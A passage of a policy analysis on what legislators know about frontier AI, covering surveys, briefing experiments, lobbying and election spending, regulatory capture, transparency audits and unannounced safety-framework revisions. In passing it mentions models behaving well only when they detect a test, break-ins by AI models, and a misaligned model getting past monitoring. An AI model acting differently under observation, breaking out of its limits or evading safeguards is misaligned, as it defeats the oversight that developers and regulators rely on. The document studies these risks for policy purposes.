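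These answers predate ChatGPT, and the national debate has changed a great deal since. If the split has lasted, though, the expertise gap is partly a political choice, because some legislators would prefer to get their technical knowledge from industry and may not see a small government staff as a problem.

### How informed they feel

Most policymakers asked about their own knowledge of AI rated it low. When Hatz and colleagues asked local officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, just over half said no (the paper gives both 52% and 54%) and 30% said yes. In Britain, 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, although 44% were optimistic about it.

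Only 108 of 650 MPs responded to the British poll, so the 23% could easily be off by seven points in either direction. The same poll found that only 6% of MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, a result that was widely reported. Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, gives 7% for Conservatives and 6% for Labour, but the overall figure amounts to six or seven people, so the difference between the parties is not meaningful. MPs probably did have little confidence in the regulators, but they were judging those of May 2023, before Britain had its AI Safety Institute. A general election has since replaced many of those MPs.

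In a survey of Zambian parliamentarians and staff, 59% of respondents said they understood the ethical considerations around AI, 47% said they understood the privacy concerns, and 92% wanted continuous training. These percentages are higher than Britain's, but they don't show that Zambian parliamentarians are better informed, because the surveys used different questions, the Zambian one included staff, and people can mean very different things by "understanding" an ethical consideration.

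The closest figures for the European Union cover parliamentary staff. More than two-thirds of the Austrian parliament's staff have completed basic AI training, and 41% of administrative staff at the French National Assembly were using AI tools in 2025. Both parliaments mainly taught staff to use AI safely at work, for instance by keeping confidential documents out of public chatbots. This training does not necessarily prepare staff to judge a safety framework.

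A participant from Norway's parliament raised a further problem at the webinar where these figures were released, which is that politically affiliated advisers may know much more about AI than the members they advise. Such legislators depend on their staff roughly as their governments depend on AI developers, although legislators can choose their staff.

Feeling uninformed is sometimes reasonable. Most of the local US officials (57%) thought their government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it. Local officials also don't regulate frontier developers. Hatz and colleagues argue that these officials still matter because their work can influence state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington state, but the link to rules for frontier models is indirect.

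"Don't know" answers should also be interpreted carefully. About a quarter of the local officials said they didn't know how AI would affect international conflicts (26%) or the chance of a great-power war (24%) between 2025 and 2050. Nobody knows the answers to these questions, so an official who admits ignorance may have better judgment than one who confidently picks an answer.

### What national security officials say about one another

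The most detailed evidence on the expertise gap comes from the national security survey. Its respondents were unusually involved with AI. Nearly all (93%) had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and most used AI tools at least several times a week. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them to describe, in their own words, the most significant gap in their community's understanding of AI.

Many respondents said that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and that too few people had the right skills, and they linked both problems to dependence on AI companies. One wrote that there was "no independent capacity for evaluation", and another called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several worried that companies could use this expertise gap to shape policy for their own profit, a form of regulatory capture.

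Others said the community was out of date. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." They said some colleagues were only now starting conversations that specialists had been having years earlier, and that the government was months behind the newest technology.

Several limitations weaken this evidence a little. The question assumed that a gap existed, so respondents who thought their colleagues were well informed had no natural way to say so. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks, and 111 took part, so people who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The findings on understanding summarise written answers, mostly without counting how many people made each point.

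Still, these people were describing institutions they have worked in, and many would have looked better if they had said their offices understood the subject well. Their account also fits CAISSI's loss of staff.

The respondents also disagreed about the technology itself. Some thought the government badly underestimated the speed of progress, while others complained that the companies' models "fail drastically" in national security work. Both could be true, since a model can improve quickly and still be unreliable on a particular job. When asked for the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, the middle half of respondents gave answers ranging from 15% to 75%. Officials at opposite ends of that range would presumably want very different laws, even though this is one of the best-informed groups of officials that anyone has surveyed.

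### Knowledge that nobody has tested

Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test, because people who know little about a subject often don't know what they are missing. For example, Representative King presumably felt informed enough to question Google's chief executive about an iPhone, which Apple makes.

The questionnaire that Jacobson and colleagues used asked respondents how much they had heard about AI before that day, with four options from "nothing at all" to "a lot". None of its questions had a right answer, so it did not test what they knew. It defined AI with examples such as blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer and predicting what someone will buy online. A legislator who had spent a year on rules for self-driving cars could truthfully answer "a lot" without having heard of a large language model.

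Zambia's survey may have come closest to testing what respondents knew. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that it found widespread misconceptions about AI, which requires comparing answers with the facts. But the survey was meant to help plan a training course on AI in general, and the facts were probably basic.

A few answers in the national security survey can also be checked against events. Among the 42 respondents who took its optional cybersecurity section, 92% correctly judged that AI agents could already discover software vulnerabilities on their own. However, Mauro (2026), one of the survey's researchers, points out in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability the company had publicly warned about. Most of these respondents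 were cybersecurity specialists, who would almost certainly have heard about it. Their answer suggests that officials can absorb a fact quickly once a company publishes it, but it is not evidence of how much they know about facts that companies keep private.

The survey closed on 15 July, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. So the respondents, however expert, estimated the risk of losing control of AI without some of the most relevant evidence.

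Agreement among officials isn't proof of knowledge either. In the same survey, 70% of those who answered the section on biological and chemical weapons said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The officials may agree because they know something the scientists don't about the people who want such weapons, or because they have heard the same few briefings.

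A proper test of policymakers' knowledge wouldn't be hard to write. It could ask whether developers use models internally before releasing them, whether a developer needs the government's permission to release one, or what a given system card disclosed about a model's behaviour in tests. These facts are public, so a low score would suggest an expertise gap or a lack of time. A second set of questions could cover facts that a company had shared with some officials in confidence. Comparing those officials with their colleagues would show how much the access gap matters and whether briefed officials remember what they heard.

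Such a test would need frequent rewriting because the facts change quickly. Researchers might also struggle to find volunteers. Jacobson and colleagues promised confidentiality and asked for no more than five minutes, but about 98% of offices didn't take part. Politicians would probably be even less willing to take a test they might fail.

### Learning about AI from AI

Policymakers increasingly learn about issues from AI models. In Penta's survey, 27% of respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). That puts AI level with traditional sources such as experts and web searches. Six in ten respondents used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research on policies and issues (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%).

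Using AI models could narrow the expertise gap for policymakers' aides. An aide who doesn't understand a term in a system card can get a clear explanation in seconds, whether they work in a small office or one with a research department. Daily use also teaches people something about what models do well and badly.

Using public models does very little to close the access gap. A public model can summarise what a developer has published, but it cannot report test results the company has kept private. Regular users may also judge the technology by the public model, which is probably months behind the ones the company's staff use. The companies that officials might regulate also decide how their models answer questions about AI regulation. Penta's figures don't show whether this has influenced anyone, but a quarter of federal policymakers is a large enough audience to make it worth checking.

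Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI every day (69% to 57%) and to say that it helped shape their views (30% to 23%). Democrats were more than twice as likely not to use it in their daily work (13% to 5%). Axios suggests that this difference could start to shape how lawmakers understand and regulate AI. Existing views on AI may also affect who uses it, since Democrats tend to be warier of AI and keener to regulate it, and people who distrust a product often avoid using it.

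### Facts and stories

Unlike surveys, experiments can show what would happen if policymakers received better information, because the researcher decides at random who gets it. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, essentially all of them.

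Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails used three approaches, each with one version that framed AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and another that framed it as a matter of ethics and social effects. All six invited the legislator to a webinar in December 2021. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked the link to further material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

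| Approach | What the email offered | Engagement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Background on the think tank and a link to its website | – |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet | 28% higher |
| Narrative | A story about AI and a link to more | 34% higher |

One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the stories were as effective as expert information, which they had expected to have an advantage on such a technical subject. Whether the framing was economic or ethical also made no difference, and this held for both parties.

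The increases are relative to the control group, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 130 in every 1,000 would have responded to each of the others. Roughly 2,400 offices received each type of email, enough to detect a modest effect, and because they were assigned at random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the emails.

Schiff and Schiff suggest that stories did as well as facts because stories help legislators understand an issue quickly. A story about a wrongful arrest makes clear why a technical fault matters and who might complain to a legislator about it, while readers of a fact sheet on error rates have to work that out themselves.

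The way they measured engagement offers another explanation. Legislators decided whether to click before they had read the fact sheet, so the experiment compared how attractive two offers looked in an email, not what people learned from them. A story could get more aides to click but teach them less, or it could do better at both. The control email also offered only a link to an organisation's website and nothing about AI, so perhaps almost any relevant content would have beaten it by 30%.

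The stories were also about facial recognition and rivalry with China, and they went out a year before ChatGPT's release. A legislator can understand a wrongful arrest from one paragraph. It is harder to write as vividly about a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, although this summer's break-ins have given storytellers more material.

### Who reads the email

Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged with the emails much more overall. State legislatures range from those in session for about a month each year to those with large permanent staffs. Schiff and Schiff also found that offices engaged more with both facts and stories in states with less prior experience of AI policy.

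Interest was higher where legislators had done less on AI, which is encouraging for anyone trying to inform them. But the legislatures with the least capacity, which probably have the fewest other sources of information, were the least likely to respond. Sending the same free briefing to every state would therefore help well-staffed legislatures most, and could widen the gap between them and the rest.

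Schiff and Schiff couldn't randomly assign staff to legislatures, so it isn't certain that resources caused the difference. Better-resourced legislatures tend to be in larger and richer states, which may have more technology companies and more voters who care about AI. Part of the effect may also arise because larger offices have more people who might open an email and click.

Even so, the result fits the idea that limited attention is a separate bottleneck. A part-time legislator with no policy staff is an extreme case of the buyer with limited attention in Milgrom's model. A law requiring developers to publish more information will do little for her unless someone in her office has time to read what they publish.

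The follow-up survey by Jacobson and colleagues got no responses from California or Texas, despite their legislatures' better resources. The sample of 44 states therefore leaves out California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters and whose legislators may have the most influence over them.

### From a briefing to a vote

A legislator who clicks on the fact sheet might not understand it, might understand it but not change her mind, or might change her mind but still vote with her party. Two other experiments studied these later steps, though neither was about frontier AI.

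In a national survey for *Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee presented local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that the evidence would sometimes suit Republicans and sometimes Democrats. Policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. This result may not extend to frontier AI, because the findings Lee presented were already settled among experts, while on many questions about frontier models experts disagree or don't know the answer.

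Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, went further and measured what legislators did. In this experiment, a staff member for the Veterans Caucus of a US state legislature briefed legislators one-to-one on bills about veterans, using non-partisan technical research. Zelizer selected the bills for briefing at random and compared legislators' support for those bills with their support for the others.

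Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it. Most of the briefings were favourable, but in one the staffer pointed out a flaw in the bill's drafting, and legislators who heard that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. Legislators were therefore responding to the content of the briefings and not only to a friendly pitch, and at least some had been holding back from cosponsoring other bills because they didn't know enough about them.

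The flawed bill is also the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the quality of legislation. If a briefing can turn legislators against a badly drafted bill, better information could plausibly lead to better laws. But Zelizer measured only support for one bill, and neither he nor Lee nor Schiff and Schiff assessed whether the laws that eventually passed were any better. A researcher might test this by offering technical help to a random selection of the legislators drafting AI bills, then asking independent experts to judge the drafts without knowing which legislators had received help.

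Zelizer found that briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who weren't, so the two groups moved further apart. This seems to conflict with Lee's result, but Lee measured policymakers' survey answers, while Zelizer measured whether legislators publicly put their names to bills. A legislator may have reasons to oppose a bill in public even when she accepts the evidence for it.

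The effect would probably be weaker for frontier AI, for several reasons. The staffer could find the drafting flaw by reading the bill, but the important facts about a model may be in a company's private test results. The staffer was also a colleague legislators could meet in person. Zelizer found that briefings worked best when the person giving the information was similar to the person receiving it, and that legislators trusted groups of experts with mixed politics. Few legislatures have anyone like that for AI, and a mass email is a poor substitute.

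Other people also offer to brief legislators, including the developers. The think tank and the caucus staffer were non-partisan and had no product to protect, so these experiments can't show how much legislators would discount a briefing from a company that did. Receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game were too trusting, which suggests that legislators might not discount such a briefing enough.

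## Lobbying records and interviews about industry influence

Legislators and their staff often learn about AI from the companies that build it. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, which quotes him, reports that company-sponsored briefings supply the information aides lack.

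Companies lobby partly by supplying information. Their staff explain how a model works, comment on a draft bill or suggest wording for it. One bill now before Congress is nearly 270 pages long, and an aide with no technical training who has to read it has good reason to accept the help. The information may be accurate and still favour the company. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many experts on computer chips but also makes its money selling chips, so it has a stake in any rule about chip sales.

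### How a briefing could lead to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It doesn't require bribery or false statements, and it could happen while a committee is drafting a law that would make developers report safety incidents.

1. An aide has to define "incident". She doesn't know what tends to go wrong inside an AI company, so she asks one.
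2. The company suggests covering only events that harmed someone outside it, because a small government office couldn't read thousands of reports about failed attempts.
3. The aide can't see the company's records, so she can't tell how much this definition leaves out. It could be a great deal, because most of the AI misbehaviour that companies were investigating in September had caused no known harm.
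4. The law passes with the company's definition. The regulator receives few reports, concludes that incidents are rare, and asks the same company for advice when the law comes up for revision.

But the company might be right. A regulator with ten staff could do better with fifty serious reports than with 20,000 trivial ones, in which case the aide has learned something useful. The law would read the same whether or not the company was right. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

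Showing that this was capture would require evidence that the public is worse off and that the company's influence is the reason. There is usually no way to know whether the aide would have chosen the same definition if someone equally knowledgeable, with no stake in the answer, had briefed her. But researchers can check whether she consulted anyone else and whether she had any way to test what the company told her.

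Some scholars think regulatory capture is the normal outcome. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to technology in *Law Proofing the Future*. A few companies have a lot to gain or lose from a rule, while its costs are spread across a public that barely notices. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general laws on fraud, contracts and injury. That would give companies fewer new rules to shape, but it wouldn't close the gap in access to information, because someone suing a developer would still have to find out what the developer knew.

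### What the federal filings show

Meta spent $26m on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, Google spent $16.5m, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6m, according to Transformer. The table below compares an average quarter of 2025 with the second quarter of 2026. Most of the figures come from the campaign group Issue One's two analyses of official filings, *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

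| Company | 2025 total | Average quarter, 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3m | $6.6m | $6.0m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6m | $4.2m | $5.3m |
| Microsoft | $10.1m | $2.5m | $3.0m |
| Nvidia | $5.0m | $1.2m | $1.3m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $0.8m | $2.0m |
| OpenAI | $3.0m | $0.7m | $1.2m |

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend much less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing faster. The third-quarter filings continue this pattern. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most among the big technology firms, at $5.9m. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5m combined, 61% more than a year earlier.

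These totals are inexact. POGO calculates that the three companies' spending rose 23% from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1m, but Issue One's unrounded figures for the same companies add up to $4.4m. POGO may be adding outside lobbying firms' reported fees to the companies' own totals, which would count some money twice. Google's second-quarter figure is $3.57m in Axios and $5.3m in Issue One's analysis, probably because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, as Fortune (2026) explains.

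A larger problem is that each filing gives one total for everything a company lobbied on. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, so nobody outside the company knows how much of its $26m related to AI. Bloomberg Government estimated total payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130m, but any such estimate depends on how the analyst treats filings that cover several subjects.

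The filings reveal even less about what companies told officials. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names seven lobbyists and lists the bodies they contacted, including both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. It describes the subjects in phrases such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". The form has no space for the officials a lobbyist met, the company's requests or the evidence it offered. The company's first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) also lists the lobbyists' earlier government jobs. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. People with that experience are acquainted with aides and know which of them are drafting what.

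Much of the industry's influence doesn't appear in lobbying filings. Federal law counts someone as a lobbyist for a client only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they spend working for that client, so an engineer who occasionally explains test results to a Senate office doesn't qualify. Federal reports also exclude lobbying of state legislatures, where much AI law originates. The heads of Meta and Nvidia sit on a White House advisory council on AI, which probably gives them better access than any lobbyist could.

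The totals also aren't evidence that lobbying works. Issue One writes that the industry's 2025 spending "paid off", and its main example is President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The order suited many of the companies, but the administration may have wanted it anyway. Companies also spend more when governments threaten them, so high spending can be a sign of weakness. Anthropic's lobbying spending set a company record in the second quarter of 2026, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company that June.

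### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79m across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

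The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25m each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1m, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

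Sledge's analysis of election records found that the networks spent $50.7m in the primaries, including $21.3m supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety. By Stan's figures, Public First spent nearly twice as much backing him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Bores lost to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety.

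The donors did no better in the general election. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

He may be right about the races, but election results are a poor measure of what this kind of spending achieves. Sledge traces the strategy to a cryptocurrency group that built up a huge fund to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules. If the strategy works as intended, a legislator who sees $8m spent to defeat a colleague decides not to introduce a bill, and no record would show that decision. She would have learned nothing about AI from the spending, so it would work equally well on an official who understands the technology.

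### What the experts told Wei and colleagues

Interviews can reveal some of what the filings miss. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (October 2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what capture of US AI policy would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily.

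| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Pressing officials for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
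| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

Lobbying totals relate most directly to advocacy. Agenda-setting came up more often in the interviews and is harder to trace, because if a company persuades a committee to spend its year on competition with China, the committee may never draft an incident-reporting bill for the company to oppose. Information management, the channel most closely related to the access gap, came up in only about half the interviews.

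The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it succeeds. With 17 interviews, the difference between 10 and 9 is meaningless. Experts may also name agenda-setting readily because they can see it, whereas they would be unlikely to notice a company withholding a test result. The interviews took place before almost all of the spending described above.

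Birhane, Angius and colleagues later looked for actual cases in news articles published around major international AI events. Their paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, records 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms. The most common were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The most common justifications for the mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires restraint. This is broader evidence than 17 opinions, but it depends on what journalists reported, and a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't necessarily captured the regulator who enforces it.

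### What companies put in writing

Federal agencies publish many of the comments they receive on proposed rules, so researchers can read what companies told the government. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies and used language models to extract every source the commenters cited.

The study tested a theory called information capture, in which companies overwhelm a regulator with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer. The comments didn't fit the theory. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three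 times the rate that businesses did, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to them.

Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters, and ten of those 38 were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". But a citation count measures how much of a comment an official could look up, not how much she learns from it. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite. That description might be the only information in the file that the agency couldn't have got elsewhere, or it might equally be an empty claim.

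The evidence on whether comments change rules is also mixed. Tran and colleagues review studies that find businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but also computational studies of large numbers of comments that find at best a weak link between what commenters request and what the rules contain. In one study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

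### Access to the EU's code of practice

The European Union gave companies a more formal role. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for their models. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on them. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the largest companies privileged access.

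The workshops made sense because the developers knew how they tested their models and the drafters needed to know what was feasible. But they also let the companies call a demand unworkable when few people present could contradict them. The successive public drafts show which commitments became weaker or stronger, but attributing a change to the companies would require a record of what they asked for in the workshops and what the chairs heard from everyone else. Access to the workshops didn't guarantee that a company would accept the finished code. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

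### Companies that disagree

Public First's spending on Bores shows that some of the money supports regulation, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

A request for regulation can be self-interested too. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business has no need to capture rules it created. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business. They may also want a rule because, as in Laufer and colleagues' model, each company would invest more in safety if it could rely on the others to do the same. Companies with either motive can send Congress identical letters, so officials have to judge the proposed rule on its merits,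 including what it would cost a new entrant.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, among others. A regulator that excluded AI developers would still hear from all these groups, which have their own interests to protect.

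A government that excluded AI companies from policymaking would lose facts it can't get elsewhere. Wei and colleagues are concerned about regulatory capture, but they still call industry participation an important part of the policy process. That participation is safer when companies disagree, because an official who hears from both OpenAI and Anthropic about a bill can ask each to respond to the other's objections. This helps only where their interests differ. Every frontier developer probably has some reason to keep the details of its internal deployments private, and none can see much of what its rivals do internally. If they all told an official that reporting on internal use would be impractical, she might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

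## Audits of what developers publish

Several research teams now systematically audit what AI developers publish. Their audits show which facts developers keep from the public and whether that is changing. They are weaker evidence of what officials know, because governments overlook some of what is public and receive other information in confidence. What companies tell officials in meetings also seldom becomes public.

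### The Transparency Index

The best-known audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other products build on, and they include all frontier models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which is still the latest on the project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

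Each of the 100 indicators measures whether a company discloses a particular fact. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

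The final average was 41. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14.

| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Training data: size, languages and subject matter | 15% |
| Usage: how much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, including energy use | 26% |
| Impact: which products, customers and governments use the model | 29% |
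| Training data: how the company obtained it | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release: terms of use, update logs and similar | 69% |

The total score is a poor guide for an official concerned with severe risks, because every indicator counts equally. A company gets as much credit for reporting how much water it used in training as for saying what level of risk would stop a release. IBM is also not a frontier developer, and it put the total cost of one of its models at about $10m. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources, but they earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% of the points for safeguards built into the model, about twice the average in both areas.

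Even so, only four of the 13 companies published the results of pre-release risk tests at launch, while 12 published the results of pre-release capability tests. Good capability results help sell a model, but Wan and colleagues suggest that risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

### Whether companies are disclosing less

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of that fall may come from changes in method. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. Every company in the 2024 edition wrote its own report, but only about half did in 2025, and companies that write their own score roughly twice as high as the others.

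Better evidence comes from facts that companies have stopped disclosing. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a supplier. In 2024 Meta disclosed how many chips it had used to train its flagship model, but for its 2025 flagship it disclosed only the type of chip and the total hours. These are real losses of information, though a few examples can't show how common such losses are.

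*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the Index's indicators, all about a model's initial training, to 41 models or groups of models whose weights anyone can download. It then compared successive releases from the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Disclosures could change even when the score did not. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two unusually open models, both scored 17, but the newer one gained three disclosures and lost three others. The sample leaves out closed models, so the results don't directly cover the leading products of OpenAI or Anthropic.

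Scores also depend heavily on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The average was 64% of the available points, and OpenAI's two downloadable models got 74%, about twice the company's score on the Index. The two scores cover different models as well as different questions, but a company could truthfully quote either one to a legislator.

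### Changes that companies don't announce

A safety framework is a set of promises, so an official who relies on one needs to know when the promises change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from the seven companies with more than one. The comparison had four steps:

1. Divide the older version into separate commitments, meaning statements that the company will or may do something.
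2. Find each commitment in the newer version and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. List any new commitments too.
3. Count a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result.
4. Check whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

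The companies published accounts of eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. They clearly announced 140 of these changes and left out 118. For the other 134, they gave only a general hint, for example that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. xAI made the remaining four revisions and published no account of them.

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

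An early version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version keeps only a clause about third-party evaluation, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this change. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had given a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. Google DeepMind removed that figure, and the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

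Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases alone, and the other coders were all versions of Claude. The second coders often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but seldom about whether the company's account mentioned the change at all. The count of 118 unmentioned changes is therefore more reliable than the division of the remaining changes into 140 and 134. Counting each section of a framework as one unit lowers the share that companies left out from 30% to 20%.

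Readers could have found these changes by comparing the published versions. The EU AI Office could do the same, since it already receives every update from companies that have signed the EU's code of practice. Companies could also make the comparison unnecessary by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic did this for five revisions but not for its largest, which made 86 material changes. By contrast, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists even a spelling change from "behaviour" to "behavior".

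### What companies could say about internal use

The Transparency Index scores released models, so it barely covers internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes four categories of information that companies should report about it.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computing they use | Reveals strategy, such as a new training run; may push rivals to speed up |
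| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human direction; how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews | Shows competitors how the company works; attracts criticism from the public or regulators |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring exists; whether staff have tried to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, get past the safeguards; exposes weak ones |
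| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how staff report incidents | Embarrasses a company with poor procedures; lets others defend their own by pointing to a weaker rival |

For most of these risks, the paper suggests that developers publish a summary and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted evaluators. This would work well for business secrets and security. Developers would still risk a regulator disliking what it reads, but that is why an official would want the information.

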